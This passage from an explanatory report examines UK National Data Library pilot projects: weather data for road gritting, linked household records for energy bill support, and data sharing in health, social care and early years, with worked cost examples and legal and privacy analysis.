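Suppose it costs a council £500 to grit one route, and an untreated icy night on that route costs £5,000 on average in crashes, injuries and delays. These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented. If the chance of ice is *p*, leaving the road alone costs *p* × £5,000 on average. Gritting pays when that is more than £500:

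*p* > £500 ÷ £5,000 = 10%

At a 4% chance of ice, the expected loss is £200 and the lorry should stay in the depot. At 30% it is £1,500, so the council should send the lorry, even though the road will probably not freeze. A forecast of "ice unlikely" would be correct on both nights but wouldn't help the council decide whether to grit, so the council needs probabilities. The threshold also depends on how well grit works. If grit prevents only 80% of the losses, gritting is worth the money when the chance of ice is above 12.5%.

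Now suppose the council has ten such routes and one forecast for the whole district, which gives a 12% chance of ice. Assuming that grit works perfectly, it should treat them all. A more local forecast shows that two routes in a valley have a 40% chance and the other eight have 5%. The average is still 12%, but the best plan is different:

| Plan | Cost of gritting | Expected loss from ice | Total |
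|---|---|---|---|
| Grit no routes | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Grit all ten | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Grit the two valley routes | £1,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 |

With the local forecast, the council saves £4,000 on gritting, but people on the eight untreated routes face an extra £2,000 in expected losses, so the overall saving is £2,000. A council might reasonably refuse that trade, particularly as highway authorities in England and Wales have a legal duty to keep roads safe from ice as far as is reasonably practicable. DSIT's phrase about gritting "the roads that actually need it" understates the difficulty of this choice.

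The saving also disappears if the local forecast is wrong. If the eight routes actually had a 15% chance of ice, treating only the valley would cost £7,000 on average, more than gritting everything. So the council should first compare past local forecasts with what happened on its roads. On a night when every route has an 80% chance of ice, or a 1% chance, the extra detail doesn't change the decision about which routes to grit.

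Better temperature data solves only part of the problem, because a road surface can freeze when the air above it is warmer than 0°C. Shade, traffic, moisture and leftover salt also affect whether a road freezes, and a standard weather forecast doesn't include them. Many councils already buy specialist road forecasts for this reason. The project would need to improve on those forecasts, and comparing it with no forecast at all would overstate its benefit.

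CEDA, an archive of environmental data, announced the Met Office's Crowd-Grid dataset in *Improved local UK weather data freely available* (2025). Crowd-Grid is a free prototype that adds readings from members of the public to official temperature records on a 1 km grid. It gives more detail in built-up areas, where official stations can miss differences between neighbourhoods. A council could use it to find out which parts of town tend to be coldest, but it describes past weather, so it can't tell the council whether to grit the roads tonight. The Met Office's *Adding local insight* notes that it also can't show long-term trends because it lacks the official dataset's long run of records.

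The café's owner can already get a decent local forecast free on a phone, but may not know how many more hot chocolates the café sells when the temperature drops by five degrees. That information is in the café's till records, which the Met Office doesn't have.

### The research and its results

DSIT said that "researchers" were doing the tests but did not name them or their institution. It also said the Met Office had "joined" the project, which leaves it unclear who was in charge. By early December 2026 neither body appeared to have published any results. No converted dataset had been released under the project's name, no trial with a café or council had been reported, and no figure had been given for the computing power the project had received. When the government opened the National Data Library website in June, Global Government Forum's headline was about the new early years project.

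UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours of processor time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. It provides no money, so researchers would need other funding to pay someone to talk to gritting teams. Nothing published links the scheme to the weather project.

In the meantime, the Met Office has improved its Local Authority Climate Service, a set of free planning tools for councils. In 2026 it added more detailed projections, including for areas within a council's boundaries. It also worked with the University of Leeds to interview council climate officers about how they used the service. The Met Office says it added the new projections in response to user feedback, so they are not evidence that the kickstarter worked. The interviews are still a useful model for the kickstarter, because they covered what councils did with the data.

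DSIT said the project would build on the Met Office's existing AI programme, most of which has a different purpose. *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*, published by the Met Office, describes FastNet, a forecasting model the Met Office is developing with expertise from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Such models learn from past weather how conditions tend to develop, whereas conventional models solve physics equations. DSIT also funds separate climate research, which the Met Office's *AI4 Climate* describes. FastNet could make forecasts faster or more accurate, but a council would still have to feed them into its gritting system and decide what risk to accept.

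A smaller part of the programme matches the kickstarter most closely. AI Magazine (2026) reported in April that Met Office teams were exploring the use of language models to explain complex forecasts more clearly. A gritting manager might find such an explanation more useful than data in another file format, provided that it still gave the forecast's probability.

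## Linking household data to target energy bill support

The energy bills project aims to find families who struggle to heat their homes but get no help. It needs confidential records of earnings, benefits and energy use, whereas most of the weather project's data was already free to download. The government also calls the project the "Household Income Kickstarter", according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), a summary of a letter the minister Ian Murray sent to MPs that July.

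### Who holds which records

DSIT said the project would combine data from HMRC, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). HMRC collects earnings data to work out tax. Employers report wages every time they pay staff, but many self-employed people report their profits only once a year, months after the tax year has ended. DWP collects details of claimants' partners, children, rent and health to pay benefits. DESNZ is responsible for energy bill support and holds yearly gas and electricity figures for most homes. Energy suppliers hold the customer accounts, which include names, tariffs, payments and debts.

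HMRC keeps records on individuals, DWP on a claimant and any partner, and energy suppliers on whoever is named on the bill. None of them has a record of a household in the everyday sense, so a couple with a grown-up son at home could appear as three taxpayers, one benefit claim and one energy account.

This matters because the Digital Economy Act 2017 defines fuel poverty by relating a household's annual income to the cost of keeping its home reasonably warm. HMRC and DWP can help work out the income, and DESNZ and the suppliers can help work out the cost, but none of them can do the calculation alone.

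### Matching records to a household

The government has not published the project's matching method. It would probably look something like this:

1. HMRC and DWP match people by National Insurance number. This is the easiest part, because HMRC already sends DWP employees' earnings so that it can calculate Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.
2. Analysts group the people who live at the same address and add up their income.
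3. They convert each address into a unique property reference number, so that "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" and "14B Mill Rd" count as the same home.
4. They add what they know about the home, such as its size, age and energy use, and estimate the cost of keeping it warm.
5. They compare the cost with the income and flag the households that seem to need help.
6. A department sends the names and addresses of those households to energy suppliers, which look for them among their customers and take money off their bills.

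Income records can be wrong from the start. In a written answer of 4 December 2026 (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026), the DWP minister Baroness Sherlock said that claimants must report changes in their circumstances promptly and that staff update records when changes are "reported and identified". A woman whose partner left in October may still be recorded as part of a couple in December if she hasn't reported the change. A self-employed plumber's latest profit figure may come from a much better year.

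Grouping people by address causes other errors. A lodger's wages may make a poor family look comfortable, and someone who has recently moved may be counted with the people who now live in their old flat. The final match with a supplier fails if the account is in the name of a former partner or a flatmate. A match with the wrong customer leads an energy company to believe, wrongly, that the customer is poor. Tenants who pay for energy as part of their rent have no account to match, and homes heated by oil have no gas meter to read.

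Energy use is the most misleading record because a family that cannot afford heating uses very little, and so looks the same in the data as a family in a well-insulated new flat. If analysts treated high energy use as a sign of need, they would favour someone who heats a swimming pool over a pensioner who cannot afford to heat more than one room. The Act's definition avoids this problem by using the cost of keeping a home warm rather than the amount people spend. Analysts would then have to estimate that cost from the building's characteristics, and could use meter readings to find homes that use suspiciously little energy.

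### The existing scheme

The government already matches data to help people with energy bills, so the project has to improve on a system that works fairly well. Under the Warm Home Discount, suppliers take £150 off the winter bills of people who receive certain benefits. DWP and DESNZ identify who qualifies and check the list with suppliers. In 2024–25, 3.22 million households received the discount, at a total cost of £483 million, according to the UK government's *Information sharing for public service delivery*, a 2025 consultation on data-sharing powers. Of those households, 96% got it automatically, without having to apply.

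The 96% is the share of successful households that did not need to apply. It does not show what share of eligible households the matching found, because the total leaves out those that were not matched and never applied.

Until the winter of 2025–26, most claimants in England and Wales also had to live in a home whose type, age and size suggested high heating costs. The government dropped that test, which made the scheme simpler and extended it to many more people. By March 2026 nearly 6 million households were eligible, a minister said in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). But a family in a draughty Victorian terrace now got the same £150 as one in a new flat. The kickstarter would take account of heating costs again and also look beyond people on benefits.

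Ministers have accepted that even simple matching goes wrong. Scottish regulations debated in April 2026 included a late rebate for some households that missed out the previous winter because a supplier, the government or the energy regulator, Ofgem, had made an administrative error (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Any scheme that uses linked data would need a similar remedy, probably a wider one, because joining more records creates more chances for error.

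### An illustration: 1,000 households

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the £150. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 households cannot afford to keep their homes warm. Of these, 100 receive a means-tested benefit, which is for people with low incomes. Another 120 households receive one but can afford to heat their homes.

If the government targets people on benefits, suppliers match 95% of the 220 households that receive them. They help 95 of the households in need and miss the other 105, most of which don't receive benefits. They also pay 114 households that are not in need.

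Linking earnings, benefits and energy data requires more joins, so suppose analysts get a complete record for only 90% of households, or 180 of those in need and 720 of the rest. They correctly flag 80% of the 180 (144 households) and wrongly flag 5% of the 720 (36 households).

| | Benefit receipt | Linked data |
|---|---|---|
| In need and helped | 95 | 144 |
| In need and wrongly missed | 105 | 56 |
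| Not in need and wrongly included | 114 | 36 |
| Total households paid | 209 | 180 |
| Cost at £150 each | £31,350 | £27,000 |

On these numbers, linked data helps more households in need for less money, but some that get the discount now would lose it. If the analysts spot need equally well among households on and off benefits, they find 72 of the 100 households in need that receive benefits. The simpler method found 95, so at least 23 of these households would lose out.

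The government could avoid this by keeping the discount for everyone on benefits and using linked data only to look for others in need. That would help 167 of the 200 households in need, but it would also pay about 145 that are not. It would cost about £46,800, roughly 50% more than the benefit-based scheme.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the analysts are. If they flag only half of the households in need for which they have complete records, they find 90, fewer than the 95 found using benefits alone. If they wrongly flag 15% of the others instead of 5%, they include 108 households that don't need help, nearly as many as the benefit-based scheme does. The project could measure both rates by interviewing a random sample of households. The sample would have to include households the analysts had not flagged, because any households in need that they missed would be in that group.

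"Wrongly included" is also a harsh description of some of these households. A family on Universal Credit in a flat that is cheap to heat may still be behind with the rent, so the £150 is hardly wasted. There is also some value in a simple rule that people understand, since they can check whether they receive a benefit much more easily than they could check an estimate of what their home costs to heat.

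### The legal powers

To share tax or benefit records, a department needs a legal gateway, and the Digital Economy Act has three that bear on energy bills:

- **Section 35** lets public bodies share information with each other for a set objective. The Act must list both bodies, and regulations must also name both of them for that particular objective. One objective is to help people in fuel poverty by reducing their energy costs, making their use of energy more efficient, or improving their health or finances.
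- **Section 36** lets listed public bodies give information to gas and electricity suppliers, but only for use in schemes that the section covers.
- **Section 37** works in the other direction and lets suppliers give customer data to the government.

A couple might both work for low pay, claim no benefits and live in a cold house. Departments could use section 35 to combine data on the couple's earnings with DESNZ's data on their home. A supplier could use section 37 to share details of the couple's account. A department could then use section 36 to tell the supplier to reduce the couple's bill, if the discount came from one of the schemes covered.

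Ministers can add objectives to section 35 through regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A new objective must improve a public service or help to provide a benefit, aim to improve people's wellbeing, and support the work of a public body. Section 35 is not in force in Northern Ireland and section 36 does not extend there, so the project could not use these gateways to help people there.

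### What the 2026 regulations changed

DSIT was on the Act's list of public bodies, but no regulations had named it for the fuel poverty objective. *The Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (UK government, 2026) added it by inserting "9A, 9B," into a list of paragraph numbers, where 9A refers to DESNZ and 9B to DSIT.

The government added the two departments for different reasons. DESNZ took over energy policy when the government split up the business department in 2023, but officials forgot to update this part of the regulations. Adding DSIT was a new policy. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) says that the department was leading the kickstarter and needed to share data with other public bodies to help identify households.

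The short note at the end of the regulations is misleading because it attributes the addition of both departments to the 2023 error. As well as correcting that error, the government was giving a department new access to confidential records.

The regulations made a separate change to section 36, which now lets public bodies share information with suppliers when Ofgem requires those suppliers to reduce or cancel customers' debts, or "otherwise to assist" customers who owe them money. This change was for Ofgem's debt relief scheme, which is not part of the National Data Library.

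The kickstarter gained less from section 36. If it finds families who are not on benefits, a department can send their names to suppliers only for certain purposes. Those purposes would probably include a Warm Home Discount with wider eligibility, but a new kind of support might need another change in the law.

### Ofgem's debt relief scheme

The kickstarter and the debt relief scheme are separate and would help people in different ways, although the same regulations enable both and ministers promoted them together. The £500 million to £1 billion is the amount of debt that the scheme may clear, not the kickstarter's budget.

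| | Kickstarter project | Debt relief scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find households that need help with bills | Clear debts from the energy crisis that began in 2022 |
| Run by | DSIT, then DCMS | Ofgem, through energy suppliers |
| How it identifies people | By linking earnings, benefits and energy use | In its first phase, by receipt of means-tested benefits, with other conditions |
| Change to the law | DSIT added to the fuel poverty objective under section 35 | New measure added to section 36 |
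| Money for households | None announced | £500 million to £1 billion of debt cleared |

The debt relief scheme starts with the same rough test that the kickstarter is meant to improve on, which is whether a customer receives means-tested benefits. DWP will tell suppliers which customers do, and suppliers will write off eligible debt for those who meet the other conditions. A low-paid worker who owes £900 but has never claimed a benefit would miss out on the first phase. DSIT fairly described benefit receipt as a "proxy for low income", and departments can use it now, whereas linked earnings data is still an experiment.

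One argument for writing off the debt is that other customers already pay for it, because suppliers spread the cost of what they can't recover across everybody's bills. DSIT also expects people whose debt is cleared to pay more reliably afterwards, though the memorandum gives no evidence for this.

Some MPs want data sharing to go much further. The Public Accounts Committee's *Water, energy and broadband regulators fail to do enough for vulnerable people* (2026) put people's debts to energy and water companies at £7.2 billion in March 2025 and found that regulators had no full view of what any one person owed. The committee recommended a single central register through which companies could share information about customers and their needs. This might identify people in trouble earlier than the kickstarter could, because a missed payment shows up sooner than a fall in annual income. But it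 would also be the kind of single database that worried many of the people Ipsos interviewed.

### Consultation and Parliament

The government held a public consultation from July to September 2025, and DSIT reports 42 responses on the change to section 36. Respondents welcomed sharing data for debt relief and stressed the need for strong privacy standards. The consultation also covered a plan to use section 35 to find children entitled to free school meals and similar support, but the 2026 regulations do not include that plan.

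The public consultation did not propose adding DSIT to the fuel poverty objective. It closed four months before the government announced the kickstarter, so its 42 responses are evidence of support for debt relief, not for the kickstarter. The government later consulted only HMRC, the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, and ministers in the devolved governments, as the Act requires. DSIT reported that the devolved governments were content, but did not say what the Information Commissioner thought.

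The government had planned to have the new powers in place by spring 2026. It laid the draft regulations before Parliament on 6 July, and they took another ten weeks or so, with the summer break in the middle. UK Parliament's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) records the steps:

- **15 July:** The joint committee that checks the legal drafting of regulations considers them and does not draw them to the special attention of either House.
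- **2 September:** Peers debate them in a Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber.
- **7 September:** A committee of MPs debates them in the evening, and the Lords approves them.
- **8 September:** The Commons approves them.
- **17 September:** The government makes the regulations, which means that they are signed into law.
- **18 September:** They come into force.

Parliament could approve or reject the regulations but could not amend them. The debate on 7 September took place in the Third Delegated Legislation Committee, one of the small committees the Commons sets up to consider regulations.

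Opening the Lords debate for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the kickstarter "will enable government to identify households in fuel poverty" (Hansard, *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026*, 2026). DSIT had been more cautious in January, and no published result supports her stronger claim.

Lloyd also had to explain why the regulations would give a new power to DSIT when the government was moving that department's work on data, including this project, to DCMS. She said that ministers would make the regulations as drafted and deal with the transfer separately, and that the transfer would not affect how the measure worked. That may well be right, but the regulations were needed partly because officials had overlooked a detail in the previous reorganisation, which took them three years to fix.

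### Privacy and safeguards

To find the households in fuel poverty, analysts have to look at many that are not. In the example above, they would examine the finances of up to 1,000 households to help 144. Most of those people would get nothing in return, and few would know that their finances had been examined. The government can reply that departments already hold this information and that a computer would do most of the checking. This is a reasonable answer for a single, well-defined scheme, but a weaker one if departments keep the linked records and find other uses for them. A record of who lives with whom and what they earn would also be useful for investigating benefit fraud.

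Energy suppliers are another concern because people in the Ipsos study were most wary of private companies, and suppliers also chase customers for payment. A supplier that learned a customer was on a low income might treat them more gently, or it might demand a deposit. Departments could reduce this risk by telling suppliers to apply a discount without sharing earnings or benefit details, though a supplier could still guess that the customer was poor.

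The Act does not authorise any disclosure that breaks data protection law, and it makes unlawful disclosure of the shared personal information a crime. Officials must have regard to a statutory code of practice. Before they share anything, they are supposed to agree a business case, a data-sharing agreement and a security plan, and to assess the privacy risks. They should share as little as possible, use it only for the stated purpose and delete it when they no longer need it. The government keeps a register of the agreements, and an entry for the kickstarter would be a good sign that officials had begun sharing real records.

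These rules are sensible, but the bodies that want to share the data carry out most of the checks themselves. Ministers receive a yearly assessment of how well the powers are working, but the 2026 regulations do not require a review, so Parliament has no fixed date for judging whether adding DSIT was worthwhile. The Ipsos participants had wanted an opt-out, but the safeguards the government described do not include one. An opt-out would make sense for research, but here it could harm people who left the scheme without realising they were giving up a discount.

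### The Energy Independence Bill and progress so far

The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. The Bill could remove two limits on the kickstarter. Section 36 covers only certain schemes, and both gateways the project would use to pass on data are tied to fuel poverty. A family with a decent income and a very high energy bill might need help during a price crisis without counting as fuel-poor.

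According to the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament* (2026), the Bill would give ministers a broad power to create support schemes that suppliers deliver, including discounted tariffs, help with debt and emergency support. It would also widen data sharing to reach households outside the official definition of fuel poverty. If Parliament agrees, the government could, for example, use linked data to choose who gets a new discount tariff without first fitting it into section 36. The coalition, which campaigns for lower energy bills, complained that the Bill leaves some protections to future decisions and omits others.

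National Energy Action, a fuel poverty charity, also welcomed the prospect of new data-sharing powers but argued that the Bill's success would depend on the detail. It said Parliament had for decades judged energy laws by their technical outputs, when the better test is whether people's homes are warmer. The same test would suit the kickstarter, since a high match rate doesn't help families who never receive the money.

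The Bill is not yet law. The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, opened its second reading, the first main debate in the Commons, on 2 December, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026). The Bill still has to pass its remaining stages in both Houses, and ministers would then have to design and pay for any new scheme.

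In his July letter, Murray said that energy prices might rise this winter and that the new powers would help to identify those most at risk in time. By early December 2026, the government had not reported that the kickstarter had helped any households. It also had not published a match rate, an estimate of how many people the existing scheme misses, or a date for a trial. Families who get £150 off their bills this winter will get it through the Warm Home Discount, which still identifies them by the benefits they receive. In September, DESNZ and Ofgem were still working out how the debt relief scheme would operate.

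## Connecting records in health, social care and early years

Three of the kickstarters deal with health and care. The government describes all of them as connecting data, but they handle records quite differently. Officials have tested an online tool for the project on long-term health conditions but have not reported linking anyone's records. The social care service shows totals for an area. The early years project, which the government added in June 2026, could let professionals see each other's notes on a named child.

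### Long-term health conditions and work

The health project grew out of work that GDS had begun months before the kickstarters. *Making services work together* (2025), a blog post published that June by GDS's Service Transformation team, reported that someone with a health condition or disability may need more than 40 services from nine organisations. One person might get a disability benefit from DWP, a Blue Badge for parking from the council and talking therapy from the NHS. People told the team that these services were hard to find and often asked for the same information many times. The post also said that 2.8 million people were out of the workforce because of long-term sickness, 675,000 more than in 2019, but did not estimate how many of them would be working if the forms were simpler.

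The relevant records are spread across several bodies. GP surgeries hold diagnoses and any fit notes, which certify whether a patient can work. DWP holds benefit claims and assessments, and councils hold applications for parking badges and council tax reductions. DSIT did not say in January which of these records it might combine or which officials would see the combined data.

GDS had published the results of one test a week earlier, in *Helping people with health and work* (2026). When a physiotherapist at a GP practice in South Tyneside gave a patient a fit note, the patient also got a text message with a link to a prototype website. The site was for people who had a job and might need help to keep it. Volunteers from the National Rheumatoid Arthritis Society also tried it. People said the site was helpful and spent most of their time on the information about fit notes, sick pay and going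 back to work.

GDS did not say how many patients received the text, how many opened the link or whether any of them stayed in work as a result. The test also couldn't show whether sharing records would spare people from repeating themselves, which was DSIT's main question. As GDS describes it, the site gave people information but did not pass any between services. The test does suggest that a well-timed text message can help without any data linking. GDS listed better data sharing and use of the NHS app among the next steps, but by early December 2026 it appeared to have published no further results.

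### Where the nine working days come from

DSIT justified the project by saying that people who are disabled or have a long-term condition spend nine working days a year on health admin. In its blog post a week earlier, GDS had written that "people" in general spend "up to" nine days, citing *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022).

Martin and colleagues surveyed 2,243 UK adults online in July 2021. They asked how long people spent on administrative chores in ten areas of life. The health chores included finding a doctor, making appointments, filling in forms and applying for health-related benefits. The 958 people who had done any of these averaged 11.9 minutes a day:

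11.9 minutes × 365 days ÷ 60 minutes ÷ 8 hours ≈ 9 working days

This is almost certainly the source of the figure. But the 958 were people who had done any health admin, so they would have included healthy people booking a check-up. Across the whole sample, the average was 5.1 minutes a day, or just under four working days a year.

Multiplying by 365 is also doubtful. Martin and colleagues asked some participants about the past month and others only about the previous day. If someone in the second group had spent half an hour on the phone to a surgery, multiplying by 365 treats that call as if they made it every day of the year. But people in poor health who did any health admin spent about seven minutes a day longer on it than others did, after allowing for age, income and financial well-being. So the true figure for the people DSIT had in mind could be above or below nine days.

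Another part of the study gives the project better support. Participants imagined that they might qualify for a one-off government payment worth a week's household income. Some read that they would have to fill in a short form, while others read that they would face either an unpleasant phone call with an official, or a ten-page form and an appointment in person. People were less likely to say they would finish the harder applications, and the effect was stronger for those in poor health. They may behave differently when the money is real.

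Linked records would save only some of the time the survey measured. DWP might ask a claimant for less evidence if it could see a GP's letter, but the claimant would still have to ring the surgery for an appointment.

### Get Adult Social Care Data

The social care project is the furthest along, mainly because it started first. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) was already building the service, Get Adult Social Care Data, when DSIT announced it as a kickstarter. DHSC (2026) published an assessment of the alpha phase in March 2026, but the assessment took place in September 2024, sixteen months before the announcement. By the time of the assessment, the team had spoken to 80 users and tried a language model that summarised the figures in plain words. The assessors liked both, but pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether disabled people could use the service.

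A company that runs care homes knows how full its own homes are but may know little about the rest of the district, and the service is meant to provide that information. DHSC combines data it already collects from care providers and councils with figures from other sources, and shows the results for a local area, a region or the whole of England. According to DHSC's guidance (2026), users can look up the number of care home beds and how many are occupied, the number of adults receiving care at home, unpaid care, council funding, dementia rates and the age of the population. They can also read each council's "market position statement", in which the council describes what care local people need and what it intends to buy.

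Suppose two neighbouring districts each have 900 care home beds, with 870 occupied in one and 700 in the other. A company planning a new home would probably choose the fuller district. It might then read in the council's statement that the council wants to pay for more care in people's own homes. In that case, the company would have to fill its beds with people who pay for themselves.

The figures could also mislead the company. The second district may have 200 empty beds because few people there need care, or because its homes are bad. The service leaves out data on quality, so the company could not tell which. It also leaves out data on the workforce, so the company could not tell whether it would find enough carers to open a home. The count of occupied beds also misses people who need care but don't get it.

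All of this data is aggregated. DHSC says the service does not include "person-level data", so a user can see how many people in a district receive care at home but not who they are. The service holds some personal data about its users, such as the names on their accounts.

DHSC has individual care records as well, but it collects them separately. Since April 2023 councils have had to send it a record of each request for support, assessment, review and service. DHSC's *Adult social care client level data privacy notice* explains that this makes it possible to link "pseudonymised" health and social care records across the country for the first time. A code replaces each person's name, so an analyst can see that the same woman went into hospital and then into a care home without knowing who she is. Somebody who knew the dates might still recognise her, so these records need more protection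 than a table of totals. DHSC adds them up to produce official statistics, which it still labels "in development" because it expects quality problems with such a new source.

Totals can reveal data about a single care home. If a district has only one home, the district's figure is that home's figure, which would be useful to a competitor. DHSC's *Terms of use* (2026) divide the data into figures anyone may share, figures that users must keep inside their organisation, and the organisation's own data, which it may share as it likes. Users must not enter the restricted figures into public AI tools that might train on them, and DHSC can withdraw access from anyone who deliberately publishes them.

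Fewer people can use the service than the government first suggested. Government Technology's *Government publishes new plans for public sector data* reported in January that the service would support researchers and organisations like the NHS. DHSC has opened it only to council officers and representatives of care providers registered with the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator. DSIT had said that researchers were among those who struggled to get this data.

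VODG's *Sign up to Get Adult Social Care Data*, a notice from an association of disability charities, told care managers to expect an email during June inviting them to open an account. At the end of August the service was still in beta, the public testing stage after alpha. DHSC appears not to have published how many people use it or whether any council has changed its care planning as a result. This is the only one of the five January projects that had produced a working service by December 2026. It is hard to say how much the National Data Library contributed, because DHSC describes the service as part of its own Data Access Project.

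### The early years project

The government launched a sixth kickstarter on 5 June 2026 with Leeds City Council, the London Borough of Hammersmith and Fulham, and councils in the Liverpool City Region. It would explore connecting data from health visitors, schools and childcare providers so that the people working with a child "can actually see what each other knows", according to the UK government's *Faster support for children to get school ready*. In time, GPs and speech and language therapists might see the information too. The councils were asking parents when better data sharing would have helped them.

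The case for the project rests on the government's statement that 32% of all children, and 48% of those eligible for free school meals, start school without the basic skills they need. Global Government Forum described the second group as children "whose parents receive certain social security benefits", which is roughly the same thing, because families usually qualify for free school meals through their benefits.

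The 32% matches the results of the Early Years Foundation Stage Profile, an assessment of every child in English schools. In the latest results, 67.7% of children reached what the government calls a good level of development and 32.3% did not. *Mapping early years practice in England*, from the research and innovation foundation Nesta, explains that teachers complete the profile at the end of the reception year. The figure therefore reflects what children could do after most of a year at school, not on their first day.

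The government wants 75% of children to reach a good level of development by 2028. If they do, the kickstarter may not be the reason, because the government is also opening up to 1,000 family hubs. To find out, officials would need to compare the councils taking part with similar ones that are not.

### One child's record

The government has not published a design, so this is one way the sharing could work. Ella is invented and lives in Leeds.

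1. When Ella is two and a half, a health visitor, a nurse who supports families with young children, carries out the standard development review. Ella's mother fills in the Ages and Stages Questionnaire about what her daughter can do. The score for communication is low. The health visitor enters it in the health service's system and plans to check again in three months.
2. A worker at Ella's nursery notices that she often ignores instructions. She writes this on a paper form and puts it down to stubbornness.
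3. Ella's GP treats her third ear infection of the year and records it in the surgery's system.

Together, the three notes suggest that Ella may have trouble hearing. But nobody has compared them, and her mother may not think to mention the nursery's complaint to the GP.

With shared records, software would first have to match all three notes to the same girl. The health visitor and the GP can both use her NHS number, but the nursery may not have it, so software might have to match her by name, date of birth and address. The GP would then see the low score and the nursery's observation alongside the ear infections, and could send Ella for a hearing test. The nursery would learn that she may have trouble hearing rather than being stubborn, and could seat her near the front. A speech therapist who met her later could read her history without asking her mother to repeat it.

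Ella benefits only if the GP reads the shared notes during a short appointment and the hearing clinic has a place for her, and better data won't shorten the waiting list. The data also has to be good, which is why Alison Morton, head of the Institute of Health Visiting, asked for better quality as well as more sharing. The nursery's form can't be connected to Ella's other records if it stays on paper.

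Data sharing often depends on whether the professionals happen to know each other, according to Nesta's *Harnessing data to improve early-years support in York*. York's council has linked early years data from education and health in anonymised form. Data like this could show the council which neighbourhoods are missing out on development reviews, but a nursery couldn't use it to learn about an individual child.

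### Sharing for care and publishing statistics

A handful of people need to know exactly who Ella is to care for her, but nobody who reads a published statistic should be able to tell that she is in it. If Leeds reported that 300 two-year-olds had missed their review, the council could act on the number without any of the children being identified. It would have to leave out very small counts, because they could still identify a child.

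Mistakes also have different consequences. One wrong record among 10,000 barely changes a percentage, but if the GP sees another child's history under Ella's name, Ella may get the wrong treatment. A surgery can withdraw a login from someone who misuses it, but nobody can recall a table that strangers have already downloaded.

The government said that data from the early years project might inform a new collection on the library's website, where all data is aggregated, and that "more detailed data" would go only to the services that need it. Both uses could draw on the same notes, so the councils will need one set of rules for what professionals can see and a stricter set for what goes on the website.

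### Confidentiality

Doctors and health visitors have a duty to keep what patients tell them confidential. They can normally share it with others treating the same patient, because patients expect that, as when a GP refers someone to a hospital and sends the hospital a letter. It is much less clear that a mother expects her health visitor's notes to reach a nursery. Those notes may mention her depression after the birth or a violent partner, and the nursery worker may live on her street.

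The government promised "robust safeguards and strict data protection standards" but gave few details.

| Objection | What the government said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nursery staff could read private notes about a parent's health | Only "necessary services" would get detailed data | Which parts of a record each profession would see |
| Parents who expect notes to travel may tell the health visitor less | Parents can share their views and experiences | Whether parents could refuse |
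| A wrong match or a hasty judgement could follow a child to school | Data protection standards would apply | Who would correct errors, and when old notes would be deleted |
| Private details could reach a public website | The website has only aggregated, non-personal data | How a new collection would hide very small numbers |

The most serious objection is that parents may say less. If Ella's mother hides her depression because she thinks the nursery will find out, the health visitor knows less than she would have without the project, and the family is worse off. The government did not say which statutory power, if any, the councils would rely on to share the records.

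Failing to share data also does harm. Child of the North, a group that includes researchers at the University of Leeds, argues in a report that connecting children's data is "literally a matter of life and death", according to the University of Leeds' *Leeds experts call for national connected data model to transform children's services*. This argument is persuasive for children in danger, but professionals can already share information without consent when they believe a child is at risk of serious harm. Sometimes they don't because they are unsure of the rules or have no easy way to do it. The UK government's *Government response to the Health and Social Care Committee's fifth report* records that the Commons committee asked for a data-sharing toolkit for this sort of problem. A toolkit would be cheaper than a new system and would expose far fewer families' data.

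For a child like Ella, the councils could get most of the benefit by sharing very little. The nursery needs to know that her communication score was low and that she is waiting for a hearing test, but it doesn't need the health visitor's notes. A short summary would also be easier for a busy GP to read. Child of the North wants data to stay under local control, which would fit this approach but wouldn't settle who can open a record. *Building trust in data use across health and social care*, by Care England, which represents care providers, calls for a "clear, enforceable framework" designed with the public. The promises made in June did not yet amount to such a framework.

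By early December 2026 the government appeared to have published no results from the three areas, and had not reported that any professional had seen a shared record.

### The Health Data Research Service

Researchers who want to study NHS records have a separate route, a government-owned company called the Health Data Research Service (HDRS). It is meant to help approved researchers find patterns across many patients, and a GP could not use it to look up an individual patient.

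BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported that the service launched in July, but the single front door was not yet complete. On 6 December the HDRS company wrote in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) that the service "is being built". That day it also announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects. In one, University College London will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records to find out who is most at risk of heart disease and what most affects survival. In another, Great Ormond Street Hospital will lead a comparison of children's treatments across fourteen hospitals. Researchers will analyse the data in secure environments. A further 43 projects are improving the technology in the four nations.

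Paying for research arguably meets the government's promise that HDRS would begin delivery by the end of 2026. Building the single point of access to the country's health data is a much bigger job, and the target for finishing it is still December 2030.

HDRS can build on the network of secure environments that the NHS already runs. These were hosting 559 research projects in December 2025, according to NHS England's *Data for Research and Development Programme* (2026). That evaluation found that the programme behind them had only partly met its five objectives, and that regional teams were essential because they understood how local hospitals had set up their record systems. A single access point will still depend on people like these to explain what the data means.

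Public trust could decide whether HDRS works. The privacy campaign group medConfidential accepts in *HDRS could be good* (2026) that the research could be very valuable, but argues that projects that are not "consensual, safe, and transparent" lose public confidence and fail. Patients can already choose whether the NHS shares data from their health records for research and planning. That choice doesn't cover data shared for a patient's own care, so a parent who objected to the early years project could not use it to keep a health visitor's notes from a nursery.

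## How data.gov.uk became the National Data Library

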